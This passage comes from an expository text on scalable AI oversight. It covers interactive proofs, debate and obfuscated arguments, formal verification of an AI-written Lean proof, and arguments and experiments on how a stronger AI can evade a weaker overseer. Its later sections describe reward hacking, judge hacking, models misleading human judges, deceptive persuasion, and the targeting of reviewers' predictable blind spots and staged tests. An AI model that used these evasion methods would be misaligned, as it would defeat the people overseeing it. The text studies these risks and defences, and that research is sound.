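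Interactive proofs can settle a large class of questions. PSPACE contains every question that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. One example is which side wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves, if both play perfectly. IP contains the questions that a polynomial-time verifier can settle by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that the two classes are identical (IP = PSPACE).

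The proof translates a long calculation into algebra in such a way that one false step changes the result almost everywhere. A few random checks will then probably expose it. Freivalds' test, a method for checking multiplied tables of numbers, works on a similar principle. Suppose an AI system claims that *C* is the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 tables, *A* and *B*. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes about a billion multiplications. The reviewer can instead pick a random column *r* of zeros and ones and check whether

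*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

which takes about three million. If *C* is wrong anywhere, each test exposes it at least half the time, so ten tests miss it less than once in a thousand.

### When the verifier is a person

The classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check perfectly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for human error. In its protocol, a person questions a language model about a fixed claim, and each check the claim passes adds evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it as soon as a check fails or the permitted rounds run out.

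Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model answers. The proof requires limits on how often each check lets a false claim through and how often the person makes a mistake. Suppose that, with human error included, a false claim passes each check at most 60% of the time and a true one at least 98%. Requiring six passes would let through fewer than 5% of false claims and at least 88% of true ones. Requiring 20 would stop nearly all false claims but might reject a third of the true ones.

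Checks with known limits are hard to find. One example is a conference schedule that the model claims has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement at random has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the conflict. The reviewer would need about 149 such checks for a 95% chance of finding it, so checking all 50 requirements in turn would be faster. Freivalds' test avoids this problem because at least half of the possible tests detect even one wrong entry in a matrix product. Most arguments in ordinary language are probably more like the schedule, in that a random check can easily miss a single error.

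Nobody has tested the protocol on people. Zhang and colleagues' simulations used a second language model in place of the human. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. Letting people question a model freely doesn't supply the limits that the theorem needs, since Recchia and colleagues' participants could ask a model anything and still missed most of its errors.

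Human judgement creates another problem, even if the person never makes a mistake. IP = PSPACE applies to questions with an exact mathematical definition, because the algebra that spreads an error around needs a formula to work on. Nobody can write a formula for whether a contract is fair. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat human judgement as a black box, which an algorithm can consult but not look inside, and point out that the theorem is false for calculations that consult one.

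*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single prover can still sometimes be enough. The verifier can spot-check the human judgements behind a conclusion if the conclusion would survive errors in a small share *ε* of them. The most efficient version needs on the order of 1/*ε* judgements, so a conclusion that could survive 1% of the judgements being wrong would take something like a hundred checks, however many judgements it rests on. Spot-checking does not work if the conclusion depends on every one of a million judgements being right.

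### Adding an opponent

Debate deals with the black-box problem by adding a second prover. In the game Irving and colleagues describe, two AI systems see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system only for winning. Both may give the same answer, so the game doesn't force either to lie.

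One of the paper's examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six. Bob asks her to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of these counts must be false, and Bob picks a false one for her to split again:

| Range Bob challenges | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
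| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

Alice has now committed to 15 being prime, and the judge only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes below 2^40, roughly a trillion, would take 40 rounds. The judge would check some addition along the way and test a single number at the end.

In the general version, a polynomial-time algorithm *H* replaces the human judge. Alice can win if she has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, for every reply *x*₁, she has a further statement *x*₂, and so on, until *H* accepts. The judge can settle NP questions from one statement with no reply, and any question in PSPACE from polynomially many statements if both sides play perfectly. A single prover can reach the same class, but Chen and colleagues note that the debate result still holds when the calculation uses a black box.

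The judge may also have very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which one debater writes out an entire calculation and the other points to a step and says it is wrong. The judge looks only at that step. For a calculation with *s* elementary steps, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion steps. If debate worked this well, it would help with the volume gap as well as the capability gap.

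These results assume perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call them analogies, and say that debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which has to be tested in each setting. A judge might hold a false belief that no single line of argument can correct. Chen and colleagues add that the two debaters need equal abilities, because a much stronger liar might win.

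One of the least realistic parts of the original theory of debate is that an honest debater might need an exponential amount of computing to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in 2023 that let the honest debater win with a polynomial amount, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the calculation is, and the protocols also cover human judges who sometimes answer the same question differently. For example, a person might have to read only a few sentences of a long contract to settle a dispute about it.

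In exchange, the honest debater must be able to write the whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be impossibly long even when the AI system's reasoning is short. The natural solution is to break the argument into parts and expand only the disputed ones, as Alice and Bob did with the primes, but Bob could do that only because he knew the true count for every range.

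### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was at fault.

A computer can quickly show that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose, for example, that Alice falsely claims such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number. If he challenges a range that really has no factor, everything Alice says from then on is true, and the judge finds no error even though her original claim is false.

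Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this trick. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build a dishonest argument, the debater picks a plausible claim that would support the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being false. The debater then defends that claim with another of the same kind, and keeps going until they are either defending something true or have collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

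They conclude that debate can only establish arguments that are small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn them. If a million-step argument has one fatal flaw, checking 1,000 random steps has a 0.1% chance of finding it. If it would take 10,000 flaws to make the conclusion wrong, and the conclusion is wrong, the same sample would almost certainly include one. Chen and colleagues' result for a single prover depends on the same kind of robustness.

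*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes debate so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice still breaks her argument into parts, but Bob only estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then pick a part and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't show that any of these estimates is far off, so she gains little from the obfuscation.

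Bob can also use slight doubts about many parts to defeat an honest argument that needs all of them. The guarantee for honest debaters therefore covers only "stable" arguments. An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of changing when each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has *ρ* = 4. For a chain of 1,000 necessary steps, *ρ* is 1,000. The reward guaranteed to an honest debater shrinks quickly as *ρ* grows, and the protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, including some correct ones.

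A long mathematical proof is among the most unstable kinds of argument, since one wrong line can ruin it. The main theorem in an earlier version of this paper contained an error, which three of its authors found and fixed. For mathematics, however, an alternative to debate is to have a computer check every line.

### What people had to check in the Riemann proof

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a program called a kernel can check each step against fixed rules of logic. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long. A day later, the developers of Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*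 (2026).

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took three minutes and 15 seconds to check the whole proof. A person reading at five seconds a line would need about 2,950 eight-hour days, and would probably miss any mistake in it. Oversight can therefore be reliable even when an AI produces far more than people can read and is far more capable than its overseer, provided that people check the statement, the definitions it uses and the checker.

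The statement, which takes up a few lines in Mathlib, is that every zero of the zeta function, a particular function of complex numbers, has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the point 1, where the function needs special treatment. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean (2025)* describes how mathematicians had added the definitions and the statement to Mathlib more than a year earlier, so experts could examine them long before there was a proof. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly this statement.

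A formal statement of a theorem can easily be wrong. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but this version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, but a different mistake could make a hard theorem trivial to prove. Definitions can also be too long to check easily. A formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully.

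A formal proof may also cover less than people assume. OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't follow the written one. That doesn't make the Lean theorem false, but someone who reads the paper may be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

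The checker can have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's kernel and an older version of an independent checker both accepted a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to two unrelated bugs. He takes it as evidence that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed both bugs to pass both programs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more skeptical, and knows of no case in which an independent checker has caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted.

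Lean's developers responded with a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the program and the proof, closely supervised by the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that people still have to trust the set theory behind the proof and the software that turns con-leche into a running program. A second version in another programming language reduces the risk from that software. Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche* how the community used con-leche on the Riemann proof soon after its completion.

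This kind of checking could help the payment-system engineer who had to approve a new encryption routine without understanding its mathematics. The engineer could require a formal proof that it gives the same output as the old one for every possible input. A computer would check the proof, and the engineer would only need to understand the statement being proved. But that statement might not cover timing. A routine that always gives the right output can still take slightly longer with some secret keys than with others, which can let an attacker work out the key. The engineer would have to know about this kind of leak to ask for a proof that rules it out.

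### Goals, delays and arbitrary programs

An expert can add timing to the specification of an encryption routine. For many other goals, nobody knows how to write a complete specification. A company may want its fraud filter to treat customers fairly, or its research agents to choose promising experiments. It can ask for a proof that the filter rejects equal shares of two customer groups, but the proof would show only that the filter meets that condition, and fairness may require something else. Debate is more promising for such goals because it can use human judgement directly, but then it depends on how good that judgement is.

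Some answers are hard to check because the evidence doesn't exist yet. Suppose an agent claims that a new database design will still be easy to maintain in ten years. Two debaters can argue about similar designs, but neither can show the judge the outcome. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which can't be debated usefully if nobody ever reveals the coin. A company can run a small trial and wait for the results, but an agent that makes thousands of such decisions a day will make many more before the first results arrive.

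Arbitrary programs can be hard to check even when the goal is exact. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers properties of what programs do, such as whether a program ever leaks a card number. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

To see why, suppose an algorithm could always determine whether a program will leak a card number. Take any program that never leaks one, and add a final instruction that does. The new program leaks a number if and only if the original program finishes, so the algorithm could determine whether the original finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. A more intelligent overseer wouldn't help, because the theorem applies to every algorithm, including any AI system that runs on a computer.

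Rice's theorem rules out a test that gives the right answer for every program. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, or build a test that sometimes answers "don't know".

### Accepting only work that can be checked

An overseer can reject any program it can't determine to be safe. The agent then has to supply a program simple enough to analyse, along with a proof that it is safe. Linux already does something similar with small programs that users load into its core. It refuses any that its checker can't show to be safe, including some that are harmless. Prover-estimator debate likewise rejects correct arguments if they are unstable.

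This is the best answer to the objection from Rice's theorem, because the overseer no longer has to judge arbitrary programs. It also works against obfuscated arguments, since the overseer can reject an argument without locating the flaw. Developers may also be able to train systems to produce work that people can check. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirchner and others in which training a model against a weaker verifier made its solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. But a solution that is easy to follow can still be wrong, and a system might learn to make bad work look easy to check.

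A company that accepted only answers with proofs would have to turn down advice that came without one, even when it was the most useful, while a competitor might take it. An expert's judgement often rests on experience that they can't turn into steps a layperson could follow, and Barnes and Christiano expect the same to be true of AI systems. The payment company could reasonably insist on proofs for its encryption and for the code that moves money between accounts, where the requirements are fairly clear and mistakes are costly. It couldn't get a proof for a plan to enter a new market, and would have to decide whether to trust the system's judgement.

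## Why might a stronger system evade a weaker overseer?

Reviewers who check work that comes without a proof will sometimes approve bad work, and how often they do depends partly on what causes the faults. If the payment company's agents make ordinary mistakes, some will be obvious and others subtle, and the reviewers will catch many of them. But the same reviewers may catch almost nothing if something steers the agents towards the faults they overlook.

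The argument that a stronger system could do this to a weaker overseer has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every overseer has blind spots, meaning kinds of bad work that it tends to approve.
2. A system more capable than its overseer can predict some of them.
3. The system can choose work that falls there.
4. The overseer can't see what it missed, so it doesn't learn to do better.
5. Good results on ordinary tests therefore put no limit on how often the overseer fails when a system evades it.

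### How a 5% miss rate becomes 92%

Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of bad outputs. A system has 50 bad candidates to choose from, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting past the reviewer. The chance that at least one of them would pass is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Better reviewers help, but a larger search cancels the improvement:

| Share of bad outputs the reviewer catches | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 50 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
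|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 39% | nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |

The system can submit only one candidate, though, so it also has to recognise which one would pass. If it picks at random, it succeeds 5% of the time, however many candidates it has. Suppose it can identify 80% of the candidates that would pass, but also mistakes 10% of those the reviewer would catch for ones that would pass. By the precision formula used earlier for classifiers, a candidate it picks would then get through about 30% of the time. If it mistakes only 1%, that rises to about 81%. The system's ability to predict what the reviewer will catch therefore matters as much as the number of candidates it can generate.

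Independence is a generous assumption. If all 50 candidates are variations on one idea, a reviewer who recognises one will probably recognise the rest.

The reviewer's misses also have to be predictable for the system to exploit them. Two reviewers might each catch 95% of the faults in a test. One misses a random 5% because their attention wanders, so the system can't predict which faults will get through. The other misses every fault of one kind and no others, so they would catch nothing from a system that produced only that kind.

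An ordinary test doesn't settle how well an overseer will do against evasion, because evasion can increase the share of bad outputs that the overseer tends to miss. If evasion makes each kind of bad output at most *k* times as common as it was in the test, the miss rate can be at most *k* times as high. A reviewer who misses 5% of bad outputs in the test would miss at most 10% when *k* is 2. When *k* is 20 or more, the miss rate could be as high as 100%.

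### Yudkowsky, Christiano and Wentworth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, made a well-known version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons to expect that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns to predict their ratings learns the errors too. A more capable system also considers options that people never think of, and people can't foresee everything its outputs will do. It could choose outputs that deceive them, even about how capable it is.

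Yudkowsky compares the overseer to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner. They could study the whole design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they don't know. The comparison assumes that the system is far more capable than its overseer and that the domain is complicated. Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence might not be able to beat a person at something as simple as noughts and crosses.

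Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted much of Yudkowsky's argument, including that a system trained to predict human judgements will eventually learn human errors, and that there is probably no reward that an arbitrarily smart system could safely maximise. He disagreed mostly about less extreme systems. Christiano thinks that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development, and that Yudkowsky is far too confident that people couldn't check an AI system's most important work. Early systems might also transform the world because they are fast and cheap, while still understanding less than people do in many areas.

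The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks Christiano is badly wrong about checking. Wentworth (2024) argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that if you thoroughly research a random keyboard, carpet or fridge, you will usually find flaws that the buyer didn't notice and would have paid to avoid. Companies have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't know to look for. Wentworth expects safety research by AI systems to disappoint in the same way, because the people who commission it don't know what to look for.

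The shopping example is good evidence that overseers have blind spots and don't discover what they missed, but weaker evidence of danger, since most of these products work well enough. One commenter replied that looking into popular products had mostly revealed clever features they hadn't noticed. Another pointed out that an overseer who suspects a system can give it tasks that are easy to check. But an overseer who sees that something went wrong can't always find the cause. Another comment gives the example of a product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. If it fails, a worker may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether their own part was at fault.

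Neither side's everyday evidence settles whether a weaker overseer can check a stronger system. Most researchers and manufacturers are trying to make something good, or at least aren't searching for faults that the people checking their work will overlook. How easily people check such work may not show how easily they could check the work of a system that does search for those faults.

### Does Ashby's law prove it?

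Some researchers have looked for mathematical support in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved a "law of requisite variety" in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety here means the number of different possibilities. He imagined a game in which a disturbance makes a move, a regulator sees it and responds, and a table gives the outcome for each pair of moves. The regulator tries to keep the outcomes as uniform as possible.

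Suppose the table has a row for each of *r* disturbances and a column for each of *c* responses, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. The regulator then can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. With nine disturbances and three responses, at least three outcomes remain. If *V* is the logarithm of each number of possibilities, the law becomes:

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

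Ashby's law of requisite variety can be applied to oversight by treating the AI system as the disturbance and the overseer as the regulator. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a system with more possible actions than its overseer has responses will escape control. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law to argue that a single audit can't control a fleet of agents that keeps producing new behaviour, but calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also applies the law to AI and adds that only usable variety counts. For example, a heating system powerful enough to warm a room doesn't help if its settings never let it run at full power.

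Ashby's law of requisite variety doesn't establish that a more intelligent system can evade its overseer. The law assumes that the same response to different disturbances produces different outcomes, but when a code reviewer rejects a change, the software stays as it was, whatever the change contained. A reviewer who can only accept or reject can therefore block a million different bad changes, though only by also blocking any good ones they can't tell apart from the bad.

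Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states that the popular version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as whatever it controls, "does not hold in general". A bacterium, for example, copes with many dangers and opportunities using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

The reviewer's main difficulty is knowing which changes to reject. Ashby's game doesn't include this difficulty, because the regulator sees the disturbance's move and the whole table before responding. Ashby showed that a regulator's capacity to pass on information limits how much it can control. That limit applies to the volume gap, since a reviewer who can read 20 changes can't respond to the differences among 200, but it doesn't restrict how clever an opponent the reviewer can handle.

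### Evasion without intent

The premises describe a system that predicts its overseer's mistakes and chooses work to exploit them, but training can produce the same result without any planning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recalls an experiment in which people watched a robot through a camera and judged whether it was handling an object with its claw. Because they rewarded what looked like success, the robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, and it didn't need any concept of a judge to do so.

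Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested which of a judge's blind spots a model learns to exploit first. They trained a small language model using other models as judges. Before each run, they measured how often the model produced each kind of bad answer and how often the judge accepted it, and multiplied the two. The model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the kind of answer with the highest product. The kind the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

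Suppose a judge accepts one kind of bad answer 90% of the time, but the model produces it only once in 10,000 answers. The judge accepts another kind only 30% of the time, but the model produces it once in 100. In 10,000 answers, the model earns about one reward for the first kind and 30 for the second, so training strengthens the second much faster, even though the judge is better at catching it. A developer could use the same calculation to find the most likely problem and fix it before training begins.

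A model can learn to exploit a judge's blind spot without predicting anything, but it has to stumble on the blind spot often enough. Lyu and colleagues had to add bad answers to the model's earlier training because it almost never produced them by itself. Without them, the model didn't exploit the judge within 300 training steps. A more capable system might find a blind spot by reasoning instead of luck, but this experiment didn't test that.

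A system doesn't have to be stronger than its overseer to evade it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models to answer school maths problems, with a language model judging the answers without seeing the solutions. When one of the two trained against a judge about three times its size, the judge's acceptance of its answers to new problems rose from 68% to almost 100%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 9%. Against a much better judge, about 15 times the model's size, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy didn't change.

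Wang found that better judges were fooled less badly, but a larger lead over the model didn't reliably make a judge take longer to fool. In two comparisons planned in advance, the model fooled the judge sooner in the pair where the judge had the larger lead. The experiment covered only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model, and the one smaller judge was about equally good at maths, so the results provide little evidence about an overseer much weaker than the model.

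A few known true answers can keep a model from learning to exploit a weak evaluator. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model first became more accurate when an AI evaluator supplied its reward. With much longer training, its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Including the true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. This result is encouraging for tasks where someone can find the true answer to one question in a hundred, but the method would not help with an encryption routine that nobody at the company can assess.

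An AI system may also mislead people without being able to tell that its claims are false. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded a model only for persuading its audience. The model learned misaligned shortcuts, and the training could also make it worse at detecting fabricated claims. Starting the training with examples of honest persuasion helped briefly, but the model returned to the shortcuts as training continued.

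The evidence for intended deception comes from two kinds of experiment. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the most direct evidence of models adapting to their evaluators comes from experiments in which researchers gave the model explicit information about its training. In other experiments, researchers built deceptive behaviour into a model and found that it could survive safety training. This suggests that deception would be hard to remove, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces it.

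A learned habit of evading oversight tends to recur, including in tests that resemble the training. A system that intends to deceive may behave well whenever it expects a check, so a clean test record is much weaker evidence against deliberate deception than against a learned habit.

### What happened to the best-known human experiment

In 2024, Wen and colleagues also trained a model to answer questions about long stories, giving answers and supporting arguments that a reward model scored highly. Thirty-five human judges had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. They accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the model's training and 65.1% after it. In the programming test described earlier, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though the judges spent slightly longer on each program after the training and wrote slightly more tests.

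In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind this result, which for some time had looked like clear evidence that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. The reward model never saw the story, so it couldn't check an answer against it. The model in training usually saw only the beginning, and 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

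Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the training with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was gaming its reward. They then hid the story from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training, as in the original experiment, but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the gaming did not return, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, where the software had also cut off about a third of the problems, or any of the tests with human judges.

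The original human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but it is now in doubt whether ordinary training would have the same effect. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and say that products trained on users' reactions have already learned to mislead them. The 2024 story experiment may resemble oversight across a large capability gap more than it resembles normal training in 2024. An overseer who can't understand the work is much like a reward model that wasn't given the story, since both can reward only what sounds right.

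### How large a gap can each defence bear?

An overseer's blind spots matter little when a computer can check a formal proof or a verifier can use an interactive proof, even if the system is much stronger than the overseer. But such tasks are only part of what people want from AI systems.

Auditors regularly supervise people who know more than they do by checking their work against outside evidence. An accountant who can't trade can still audit a trading desk by asking other banks to confirm balances and comparing records that the traders don't control. This can work even when the gap in specialist knowledge is very large. But auditors and traders are usually about equally capable in general, and the approach is less useful against a system that understands the auditor's methods better than the auditor does. It fails if all the evidence comes from the system being audited. The payment company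 can compare its agents' reports with customers' bank statements, but it has no outside record that would show whether a new design will be easy to maintain.

Repetition can help an overseer catch a system misbehaving, just as it can help the system find a blind spot. An overseer can run an AI system on the same task many times without the system remembering earlier attempts, which no auditor can do with an employee. The overseer can also stage opportunities to misbehave, designing them so that misbehaviour would be obvious. Suppose a system recognises 95% of tests but misbehaves whenever it mistakes one for real work. If its mistakes are independent, 50 tests have a 92% chance of catching it at least once.

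Staged tests can work even when the system is much better at the task than its overseer, but only while the system can't reliably tell them from real work. If every test shares some detail that reveals it as a test, 50 tests may be no better than one. Christiano thinks researchers can study deceptive behaviour with such tests before it becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky expects that fixes developed on weaker systems would fail in much more capable ones.

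Overseers can also inspect the numbers that make up a system's internal activity. If they could reliably read its intentions there, they wouldn't need to understand its work, so inspection could tolerate a larger gap in ability than checking the output could. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to do this, and that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly rewards bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Christiano calls this view unreasonably pessimistic but agrees that the problem looks hard. So far the evidence doesn't justify relying on inspection alone. For example, the probe that Wen and colleagues tested was no use against faults that their model had picked up in training.

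A company can make its overseer harder to predict by keeping secret which changes it will examine closely and who will examine them. However, every reward in training reveals something about the overseer, and a language model has learned a great deal from text about how people make mistakes before anyone rates its work. Secrecy is useful for details that the company can keep changing, but it does little to hide errors that nearly everyone makes. A highly capable system could predict those without feedback from the specific reviewer.

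A system that evades its overseer most of the time may still get caught. Suppose each bad action has an 81% chance of passing, as in the earlier example, and that these chances are independent. Ten bad actions then have only about a 12% chance of all passing. An overseer that misses most bad actions can therefore still expose a plan that needs many of them, if it recognises what it has found. One bad change may look like an honest mistake, and a company under pressure may fix it and move on.

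The risk of detection may also deter a system that plans ahead. If getting caught would be nine times as bad for the system as success would be good, an attempt makes sense only with more than a 90% chance of success. But deterrence doesn't affect habits learned in training, and detecting an attempt is too late if one has already succeeded and done irreversible damage. Yudkowsky mainly worries that the first serious failure could kill everyone. Christiano agrees that people would have to get the first critical attempt right, but expects them to learn a lot from smaller failures before that.

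Being better at a task doesn't necessarily make a system better at predicting its overseer. A chess program that can beat any grandmaster can't predict which bugs a code reviewer will overlook. Christiano argues that AI systems could easily become superhuman at research before they become superhuman at persuasion, partly because developers will train them mainly for research. In that case, people might safely use a system that is far better than they are at research.

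This defence can work across almost any gap in ability at the task, but not if the system understands the overseer much better than the overseer understands itself. It is least convincing for a system trained on human approval, because that training rewards whatever wins approval. Christiano also expects training to remove systems that hide their abilities, since developers reward impressive work. That seems plausible for research skills, but developers have little reason to reward a system for revealing how well it predicts their mistakes, so this skill could grow without anyone measuring it.

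**Tests with a real opponent.** A reviewer may fail more often against an agent that is trying to evade it than it does in ordinary tests. To test for this, a company can have a person or AI system try hard to get bad work past the reviewer. The catch rate then reflects the blind spots this opponent finds, instead of an average over ordinary mistakes. If the opponent succeeds 10% of the time, that is a reasonable estimate for agents about as good at evasion, but a more capable agent, or one that knows the reviewer better, could succeed far more often.

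## What happens to oversight in experiments as the capability gap grows?

A wider capability gap hurts the overseer much more on some tasks than on others, and in some experiments a more capable opponent was no harder to oversee.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest measurements. In the experiments, 14 language models played four games, each between an overseer and an attacker that tries to defeat it. Nearly every model played both roles against nearly every other model, so some overseers were weaker than their opponents and others were equal or stronger.

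### Rating overseers like chess players

In each game, every model has one Elo rating as an overseer, *E_G*, and another as an attacker, *E_H*. The overseer's chance of winning is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E_H* − *E_G*)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so an overseer 400 points behind faces odds of ten to one against, or a 9% chance:

| Overseer's deficit in the game | Overseer's chance of winning |
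|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 100 points | 36% |
| 200 points | 24% |
| 400 points | 9% |
| 800 points | 1% |

These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. A 400-point lead in Chatbot Arena ratings may correspond to a much larger or smaller lead in a particular game.

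They expected game skill to follow a curve that is flat, then rises, then is flat again. Below some level of general ability, *g*₁, a player can't really play at all, like a toddler at chess. Above a higher level, *g*₂, extra ability is useless, because two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. In between, skill rises in a straight line:

game rating = lowest rating + *m* × (*g* − *g*₁), for *g* between *g*₁ and *g*₂

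The slope *m* is the number of points of game rating that a player gains for each point of general ability.

They first tried this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' results roughly followed the curve. Once a model's program used the winning strategy, further increases in the model's general ability made no difference.

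The straight part of the curve shows when a capability gap matters. Suppose the overseer has general ability *g*, the attacker is Δ points ahead, and the slopes are *m_G* for overseers and *m_H* for attackers. Then:

overseer's deficit in the game = *c* + (*m_H* − *m_G*) × *g* + *m_H* × Δ

where *c* is a constant that reflects which role is easier. The gap Δ hurts the overseer only as much as the attacker's ability pays off in that game. Starting from an even contest, an attacker that gains 200 points of general ability cuts the overseer's chance to 24% if *m_H* is 1, but only to 44% if *m_H* is 0.2. The middle term covers the case where both sides improve and the gap stays the same. The overseer then loses ground if *m_H* is larger than *m_G*, and gains if it is smaller.

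### Mafia, debate, hidden faults and escape

Overseers gained more from general ability in three of the four games:

| Game | Overseer's task | Attacker's task | Effect of more general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to vote out a secret Mafia member | Stay hidden while eliminating villagers | Both sides improved, overseers faster |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Argue opposite answers | Judges improved, debaters stayed about level |
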